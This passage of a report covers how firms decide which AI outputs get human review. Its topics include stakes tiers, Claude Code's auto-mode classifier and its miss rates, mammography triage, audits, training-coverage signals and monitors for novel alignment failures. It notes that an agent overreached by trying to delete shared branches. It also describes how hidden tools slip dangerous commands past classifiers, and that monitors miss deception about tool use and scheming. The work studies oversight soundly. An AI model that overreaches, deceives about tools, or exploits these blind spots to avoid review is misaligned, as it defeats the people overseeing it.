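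Part of this follows from the cost rule, because the cost of a mistake differs between outputs. In the earlier example, reviews cost $5 and mistakes cost $100, so the threshold was a 5% chance of error. If a mistake costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.005%. To be 95% sure that the model's error rate on such outputs is that low, the firm would need to see about 60,000 of them in a row without a mistake.

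*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) likewise argues that when failures are rare and serious, a firm may never gather enough cases to show that a system can safely act alone, even if every outcome so far has been good. Until the firm has that evidence, a high confidence score does not justify skipping the review.

### Sorting outputs by reversibility and reach

Few firms can estimate the cost of every possible mistake, so they sort outputs into tiers. They usually base the tiers on whether anyone can undo a mistake and how many people or systems it would affect. A wrong price on a website is easy to correct but reaches every customer. Mistakenly deleting the customer database is hard to undo and affects many people.

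*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, or in which the system has low confidence. Tiers based on stakes can therefore be used alongside triggers based on novelty and confidence.

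The firm with 500 reviews might divide its day like this. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of output | Outputs | Who checks | Human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to undo and wide reach | 150 | A person checks every one | 150 |
| Hard to undo or wide reach | 2,350 | Software, which escalates some | 250 |
| Easy to undo and narrow reach | 7,500 | Software only | 0 |
| Random sample of the 9,600 that no person has seen | – | A person | 100 |

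Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the same system can safely replace the company's passwords. Jarmak's own agents can restart services without asking, but they need a person's confirmation each time they delete a branch (a separate line of work in a code project). For the most dangerous actions, Jarmak would always require human approval, however good the record.

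Some evidence supports concentrating reviews in this way. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and others in which people reviewed only the cases that a monitoring system flagged. This raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with reviewing everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The experiment was an artificial test of covert misbehaviour by AI agents, so the gain in ordinary work could be quite different.

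### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a detailed, widely used example of this design. The agent used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that takes over most of these decisions. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

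Auto mode sorts actions mainly by what they could damage. It allows file reads and searches without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder without one, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them.

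The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

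The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons through whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
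| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At the first stage's rate, 10,000 harmless outputs would produce 850 false alarms, more than the firm's team could read. The second stage cuts that to 40 but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

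When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Organisations can also require approval for particular actions, and Anthropic applies those rules before the classifier runs.

These figures come from the vendor, as do the favourable comparisons with human approval in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which include a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring harm from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Harm that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomised,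 so differences in the users or their work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the text of a command hides the stakes

Any rule based on stakes can fail if it misjudges them. Turan's commands look alarming but are harmless, and it is more dangerous to mistake a harmful command for a harmless one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. A separate file in each project defines what the command does, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which it will do.

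They tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, as did 14.8% of 682 other tasks with a wider range of dangers. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results reflect the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic ships.

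Their alternative first runs each command in a sealed environment and records what it changes. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or undo the changes. Replacing only auto mode's classifier with this check cut the harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others.

Each hidden-tool task also had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the reviewing model had the full conversation but no report of the effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced the harm but not the false alarms. When it had a report of the actual effects, it blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

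A firm can sometimes measure the stakes instead of guessing them, but only for actions it can rehearse and reverse. It can't take back an email once a customer has read it, so it has to set the tier for outputs like that in advance, by type.

### A field test in breast screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether a risk score can allocate scarce expert attention. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. The trial randomly assigned half the women to this standard procedure and half to AI-supported screening.

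In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The developers had calibrated the system to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10.

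*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the results after two years of follow-up. By then the researchers knew about interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
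| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of showing that the AI-supported procedure did not lead to substantially more of them.

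The trial is strong evidence that a firm can move expert attention towards risky cases without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence for the allocation rule itself, because radiologists also saw the risk scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 to 10. Those marks may account for much of the extra detection. A radiologist also still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test what happens when nobody looks at the low-risk cases.

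The scores were very good at ranking the cancers that radiologists found. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that 208 of the 244 cancers (85%) found in the AI-supported group by an interim analysis were in examinations with a score of 10. But they also cite earlier studies of the same AI version in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. The cancers that people overlook seem to be harder for the software too, so a capture rate based only on the mistakes people have found can be much too high.

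### Automated reviewers that miss the same mistakes

The same problem arises when one language model checks another. Reid and colleagues warn that the reviewing model's errors may be correlated with those of the model it checks. Suppose the firm's model makes 300 mistakes a day and an automated reviewer caught 90% of mistakes in testing. At that rate, 30 mistakes a day would remain. But if the reviewer learned from similar data and catches only 40% of this model's mistakes, 180 remain, and the firm has no sign that anything is wrong.

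One remedy is to use checks that work in different ways. Jarmak would use fixed rules for clear-cut violations, such as writing outside a permitted folder, and save language models for questions that need judgement. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from auto mode's classifier so that they can't sway it towards approval. These measures make shared errors less likely, but the firm still has to find out how many remain.

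Checking more of the flagged cases won't reveal the flaws that automated reviewers miss. *SecDrift* (2026) tested AI-written programs for security flaws with two automated scanners, which found nothing in six categories. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 15 programs from each of those categories. In the category for flaws that let attackers run code in a visitor's browser, 14 of the 15 programs were vulnerable. In the category for weak encryption, 7 of the 15 were. In two other categories, all 15 were secure, so a clean scan was much more reliable in some categories than in others.

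### What a random audit can find

Suppose a firm can review 500 outputs a day and uses 100 of those reviews to audit a random sample of the 9,600 outputs that no person would otherwise see. If 2% of the 9,600 are wrong, reviewers will find two mistakes on an average day. The chance that they find none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Finding none in a day's audit is therefore only weak evidence that the error rate is low. It is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%, which would be more than 280 mistakes among the 9,600.

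The estimate improves as the audits add up. After 20 working days, reviewers will have checked 2,000 cases and found about 40 mistakes, which gives an error rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. The firm can then estimate its capture rate. At 2%, about 192 mistakes a day go out unseen. If reviewers find another 108 each day among the 400 cases they check for other reasons, the total is 300 and the capture rate is 36%. These figures assume that reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only two in three, they will measure a true error rate of 2% as about 1.3%.

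The firm can audit some tiers more heavily than others, as long as it then weights each tier's error rate by the number of unseen outputs in that tier. Suppose it audits 50 of the 2,100 unseen outputs in the middle tier and finds three mistakes, and 50 of the 7,500 in the lowest tier and finds one. The error rates are 6% and 2%, which correspond to 126 and 150 mistakes, or 2.9% of all unseen outputs. Dividing four mistakes by 100 audits would give 4%, which is too high because the riskier tier makes up half the sample but less than a quarter of the outputs.

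Random audits show the firm whether its trigger is any good, though they leave it catching slightly fewer mistakes. Critics call them a waste of reviews because 98 of the 100 audited cases are fine. Under the normal-curve model, a trigger with an AUROC of 0.76 finds 72 mistakes in 500 reviews and 62 in 400, so moving the last 100 reviews to a random audit would miss those ten mistakes but find two or three others. Without audits, the firm couldn't tell whether a day with few mistakes in the review pile meant that the model did well or that the trigger missed nearly everything. If the firm audited 20 cases a day instead, it would catch only one or two fewer mistakes a day, and after a month the margin of error would be about 1.4 points.

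Audits are much worse at finding rare disasters. Suppose one in 100,000 unseen outputs would do catastrophic harm. The firm would release one about every ten days, but an audit of 100 cases a day would catch one about every 1,000 working days, or four years. By then about 95 others would have gone out. For harms this rare, a firm can test its automated checks on invented cases, as Anthropic did with its synthetic data leaks. But if the firm can identify the types of action that could cause such harm, it is safer to have a person approve each such action before it happens.

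## Does thin training coverage predict mistakes?

Language models recall a fact less reliably when their training data rarely mention it. Sending people the inputs with the least training coverage makes sense only if this tendency is strong enough to predict individual mistakes.

### Models recall rare facts less well

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

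Models probably make more mistakes on questions about rare facts because they saw few relevant documents in training, not because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model twice, once on a large collection of web text and once after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents.

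The pattern also holds in other languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a small model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The model's chance of recalling a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) links how often facts appear in training data to how models represent them internally. For some kinds of facts, a single linear formula turns the model's internal vector for a subject, such as France, into its vector for the answer, such as Paris. In OLMo-7B, these formulas worked consistently for kinds of facts whose subjects and answers appeared together in the training data at least 1,000 times on average. For GPT-J, another small model,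 the figure was about 2,000. The better the formula worked, the more accurately the model tended to recall the facts.

They also did the reverse, using how well the formula worked to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. The estimates were approximate, but the method also worked on a model with different training data. A firm that has a model's weights but not its training text could use a similar method to estimate training coverage.

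Newer and larger models often store rare facts but have difficulty retrieving them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the text leading up to the answer and having it supply the answer, and they tested recall by asking four questions about each fact, with different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. These models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 percentage points.

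When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions, so rarity should be a weaker sign of a mistake when a model reasons first. A count of training documents also can't show whether the model retrieved the fact on a given attempt.

### The argument from facts seen once

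There is also a mathematical argument that gaps in the training data cause mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* introduced it in 2023, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that can answer questions with "I don't know". They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate can't be much lower than the share of its training facts that appear only once.

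The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the model is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to answer.

The argument begins by estimating how many facts the training data leave out, using a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times. Einstein's comes up four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three other people once each. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so Turing's estimate is that the next mention has a 30% chance of being about someone new. If N is the total number of mentions, the singleton rate is

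sr = (facts that appear exactly once) / N.

Kalai and colleagues then compare giving an answer with the easier task of judging one. In the judging task, half of the answers are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting every answer to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. For a birthday, E is 364. They prove that

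error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ.

If the training data omit a person's birthday, the model has no pattern from which to learn it, so it can't reliably distinguish the right date from wrong ones and will often answer incorrectly.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own answers have a probability above the cut-off and how often the training examples do. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because if a gap remained, the model could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

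Putting these steps together gives a bound that holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays it is

error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million mentions of birthdays and the singleton rate is 20%. The second term is about half a percentage point and the third is about 1.5 points, so a model with δ near zero must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 mentions, the third term is 90 points, so the bound falls below zero and is useless.

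A model may well memorise a fact that its training data mention only once. The unavoidable mistakes are about people whose birthdays the data never give, and the birthdays mentioned once only help to estimate how many such people there are. A firm can therefore use the theorem to predict how many mistakes to expect, but not to choose which answers to review.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested whether thin training coverage predicts mistakes, using very simple models that predict each item in a statement from the one before it. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from 0% to 50%. But repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately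 made the models miscalibrated, cut false statements by up to 40%. The singleton rate stayed the same, so it isn't the only thing that determines the error rate.

The theorem supports the training-coverage view less than it first appears to. A calibrated base model whose training data doesn't include someone's birthday should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, so a trigger based on token probabilities would flag its answer without any information about the training data.

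Counting training data becomes more useful if later training makes a model overconfident. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers end up with models that guess. They reproduce an OpenAI chart that shows GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A firm that compared those answers would still have noticed a problem.

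*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models also detected a smaller share of their own false statements when they had less knowledge of the subject. If this holds generally, a model's self-checks are least reliable where training data is thin, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

### From a trend to individual answers

The correlation of 0.93 describes how recall changes with frequency on average, but a review trigger has to predict whether the model will recall a particular fact. Liu and colleagues tested such predictions by picking a frequency cut-off for each language and predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. These predictions were right for 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek.

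In English, the predictions were right for 82% of facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting that it would be right would have been almost as accurate. The published error counts imply that about 200 of the model's roughly 240 mistakes were on facts above the cut-off, so people reviewing only the facts below it would have missed most of the mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximize the number of correct predictions, whereas a firm would rank the facts and review the rarest.

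In Greek, by contrast, nearly all of the wrong predictions were about rare facts that the model recalled correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to facts that the model had learned in English, often ones involving names. Reviewers who relied on a count of Greek text alone would therefore check many correct answers.

Thin coverage is also very common. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, but the vast majority appeared far less often. A team that can check only 5% of outputs can't review every answer about a less-mentioned country.

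A firm also can't repeat Kandpal and colleagues' main count, because they counted documents that contained the right answer, which a firm doesn't know when it decides what to review. They also tried counting documents using only the subject of the question. That count tracked accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. For example, thousands of documents may discuss Dante without mentioning the obscure detail that someone asks about.

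One solution is to measure coverage using the model's answer instead of the right one. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model look up documents before answering if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in a collection of four trillion tokens. It then checks each sentence the model writes, and looks up documents if the sentence links two names that never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in that collection.

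On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, OLMo-2-13B got 41.7% exactly right with this system and 29.7% with the best alternative. Across three model sizes and two sets of questions, the system led by 5 to 12 percentage points. The same counts also helped models with secret training data, including GPT-5, probably because large text collections cover much the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues had found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts in five such collections.

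These results are the best evidence that training-data counts can work as a trigger, but they exaggerate the advantage of counts over the model's confidence. Four of the alternatives searched for documents when the model seemed unsure. They were weak competitors, because on one of the two sets of questions, searching once for every question beat them in nearly every comparison. A needless search also wastes much less time than a needless ten-minute review, so a trigger for searches can raise many more false alarms and still be useful.

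The check also misses wrong claims about names that often appear together. Dante died in Ravenna, so plenty of text mentions both. If a model wrongly wrote that he was born there, the check would not flag the error.

### Counting the phrases in a trillion words

Zhang and colleagues tested whether phrase counts in the training data predict wrong answers. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and indexed the models' training corpus, 1.3 trillion tokens of public text. They then counted how often phrases from each question and answer occurred in that corpus. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which test general knowledge, and CoQA, which asks about a passage given to the model.

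The counts for questions had an AUROC of about 0.6 on general knowledge, enough to catch about 10% of the mistakes in the example of the firm with 500 reviews. On CoQA they had no measurable relationship with mistakes, which makes sense because the model can find the answer in the passage instead of remembering it. A firm whose system summarises contracts or answers questions about supplied documents might get the same result. Token probabilities were the better single signal on all three sets.

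The counts helped more in combination with token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so that guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the larger model, using shallow decision trees:

| Questions | Token probabilities alone | With phrase counts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
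| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gain on NQ-Open is smaller than it looks, because the fairer baseline, a plain cut-off on token probabilities, was right 64.2% of the time. Results on this set also varied a lot between runs. One branch of the decision tree was useful largely because it isolated 57 failures in which the model printed the label that introduces a question instead of giving an answer. A simple formatting check would catch those failures without an index of a trillion tokens.

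Answers with very high counts were often wrong, apparently because the model was giving stock phrases. Less common answers tended to be real names, and among those, the ones with higher counts were more often right. A trigger that sent people only rare answers would therefore miss some common ones that deserve checking.

Counting exact phrases is also a crude way to measure what a model has learned. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token phrases and 44% of five-token phrases never occurred in the training text. Some were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". Models routinely handle new combinations of familiar words, so a count of zero is often no cause for concern.

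These models are small and old, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to larger models with more training after the base stage. Nobody has shown that counts would predict mistakes better in those models. A different test, using an index that matches meanings instead of wording, might improve on 0.6.

### Unfamiliar situations and unsafe behaviour

Novelty may be more useful for detecting bad behaviour than factual mistakes. Companies often run a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. Because it is trained on known failures, it may miss new kinds of failure.

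In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called MOOD to test whether OOD detectors can help. Existing guard models have already learned from most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), pretending that a software tool had worked, hiding the use of a tool, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

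They added a perplexity score, a Mahalanobis distance or both to the guard model's score, and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. As a check on false alarms, they also translated harmless conversations into Swahili. These are the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Monitor | Failures caught, average of seven kinds | Jailbreaks caught | Insecure code caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
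| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The extra detection takes little compute. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with the best combination of detectors did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without them. But the gains were uneven, and no method caught even 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words about a failed tool barely change it.

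The Swahili result shows how badly a novelty trigger can fail. If 500 of the firm's 10,000 daily outputs were harmless and in Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 492 of them and use up nearly the whole review budget. But when Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.6% and the detector caught as many failures as before. A firm could fix this quickly, as long as reviewers recorded which unfamiliar cases were harmless.

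MOOD supports adding a novelty score to another detector rather than using it alone, because most of the detection performance came from the guard model. It also measures novelty relative to the guard's own training conversations. The underlying language model may have been trained on plenty of text about the same subjects, so the results are weak evidence about whether gaps in its training data lead to factual mistakes.

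### Whether OOD detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can't tell whether an input came from a different source than the training data, because they measure something else. A distance score measures whether the model's internal features look unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose.

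In one test, a classifier trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. With no dogs in its training data and no label for them, it was bound to get every one wrong, but Mahalanobis distance still could not reliably flag these mistakes.

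To see how much a better distance score could help, Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of ImageNet-trained image models to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Unlike a real detector, it had labelled examples of both. It still made errors on a difficult collection of images. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC there was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

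Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, and a firm can't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input it will get.

Confidence scores also failed to reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Separating the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data didn't solve the problem, because that uncertainty shrinks for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, as the training set grows.

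Supporters of the training-coverage view can reply that a classifier with three labels is a poor proxy for a system trained on much of the internet. Li and colleagues accept that training on more classes usually improves detection, because the model tends to learn more features. Their objection also doesn't apply to counts of the training text, which don't depend on what the model learned. And a trigger can be useful without identifying unfamiliar inputs perfectly. In MOOD, imperfect detectors found failures that the guard model missed, with no more false alarms on familiar conversations.

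This reply justifies using novelty as one signal among several, but it is a much weaker argument for making novelty the only trigger for review. Counting the training text, which is the method that avoids the objection, had an AUROC of only about 0.6 in the one direct test.

### Thin or dense, right or wrong

Even a perfect measure of training coverage would miss the mistakes that models make on familiar subjects. About half of the major errors in Metzger's Pali translations were in passages that looked ordinary. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors common in their training text, including popular misconceptions, although later training removes some of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how a model can also give the answer that its training data more often support, even when the prompt contains evidence for a different one.

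A trigger for thin training data sends people both kinds of answer in the first row of this table and neither kind in the second:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin training data | A fact that is rare in Greek text, which the model learned from English | A guess at the birthday of a little-known researcher |
| Dense training data | Einstein's birthday | A popular misconception that the training text repeats, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains |

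## Do thresholds still work when the inputs change?

Engineers set a review threshold by finding the score above which past answers were reliable enough, then apply it to new answers. If the cases have changed, the same threshold can let through many more mistakes without sending people any more cases than usual.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that when the distribution of cases changes, the set coverage of conformal prediction can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event, and "the prediction set contains the right answer" is one such event. If a tenth of this month's cases are of an entirely new kind and the rest are like the old ones, the distance is at most 0.1, so set coverage of 80% can't fall below 70%. If the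 old and new cases have nothing in common, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless.

### Four kinds of change

Whether a prediction set contains the right answer depends on the input, on which answer is right for it, and on the probability that the model gives to that answer. The system that sorts customer emails into four departments could run into a change in any of these, or in how often it sees each kind of email:

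| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The inputs | Customers write about a product that went on sale this month |
| The mix of subgroups | A holiday sale triples the share of emails about returns |
| The right answers | The firm moves refunds from billing to returns, so the same email now belongs somewhere else |
| The scoring process | Engineers edit the prompt, so the same email gets different probabilities |

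A change in the mix of cases can move coverage away from its target even when none of the cases are new. In the earlier example, 90% of emails were in English, and set coverage was 85% for those and 35% for the rest, which averages 80%. If the share in other languages rises from 10% to 30%, the average falls to 70%, although the model handles each email as before. If emails in other languages stop coming, the average rises to 85%, and people probably get more cases than the target requires.

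### When confidence stops ranking mistakes

Instead of using a fixed threshold, a firm could send people the model's least confident answers each day. This works only if the model's mistakes stay near the bottom of its confidence ranking, which they did not do in satellite-image models.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen image models, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. It added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, and nearly all the models became overconfident. At each level, the study set aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, as if sending them to a person, and measured how much more accurate the rest were. The gain shrank to about zero as the images got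 worse. For a few models it was slightly negative, meaning their least confident predictions were right more often than the rest.

Some of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy. If a model's accuracy is a and the tenth of predictions set aside are all wrong, accuracy on the rest is a/0.9, so the gain is at most a/9. That is 9.3 points when accuracy is 84% and 1.7 points when it is 15%. But the ranking also got worse. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far it was from a perfect ranking over all possible cut-offs, where 0 is perfect. The average was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at the middle level of cloud and 0.201 at the highest. A random ranking would score −a ln a, or roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at those accuracies. The ranking was therefore about a quarter of the way from perfect to random on clean images, and about 70% of the way at the highest level of cloud. It was still better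 than random, but not by enough to make setting aside a tenth of the predictions worthwhile.

Rescaling the confidence scores with a standard correction fitted on clean images didn't help. At the middle level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the satellite-trained models went from 0.400 to 0.403. Replacing the last layer with one designed to express uncertainty roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The clouds and noise were artificial, so the effect of real bad weather may be larger or smaller.

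Ranking can still work when a fixed threshold fails. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that a group of networks with averaged predictions still ranked its errors correctly after a severe shift, although it understated their size. A daily ranking would still have put the worst predictions first, even though a fixed threshold would have let too many errors through.

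### The same questions with different scores

Thresholds can also fail when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, aiming for set coverage of 90%. When the models answered after reading a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, set coverage fell to 74%.

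In the paper's illustration, the calibrated rule builds a set from every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. Answering alone, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the conversation, the model gives the right answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong one. In the experiment, the conversation removed the right answer from the set in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%. When the other models disagreed among themselves or were all right, coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, rose to about 94%. The shift did harm only when it moved scores towards a wrong answer.

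Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single system. Its overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but on a group of questions where confidence was low and the sets usually still contained the right answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. A firm that monitored only overall coverage would underestimate the drop on the questions where it most needed the sets to be right.

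This failure also affects which cases people see. When the conversation changed the combined system's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it without a person checking. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested and the most confident when answering alone, the figure was 71%.

A model's confidence before the conversation was a poor predictor of whether it would fail. When answering alone, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B gave right answers almost the same average probability, but the conversation lowered it by 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. How often a model changed its answer in a trial run was a much better predictor. Models that changed their answers more often tended to have lower coverage later, with a rank correlation of −0.89 in one set of experiments and −0.71 in another, each covering six models. A firm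 whose models read one another's answers could do this trial run before choosing a model.

Calibrating on post-conversation answers restored set coverage to 90% by making the sets larger. As a result, the system acted without human review on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered individually with the original threshold. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 outputs a day would have to review about 9,640.

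Smaller changes can also create a mismatch between calibration and use. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) analyses which guarantees remain valid when a firm calibrates a model under one configuration and runs it under another. It is safest to treat an edited prompt or an updated model as a new system and calibrate it again. The firm can reuse its old labelled cases because the questions and right answers are the same.

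### Reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones

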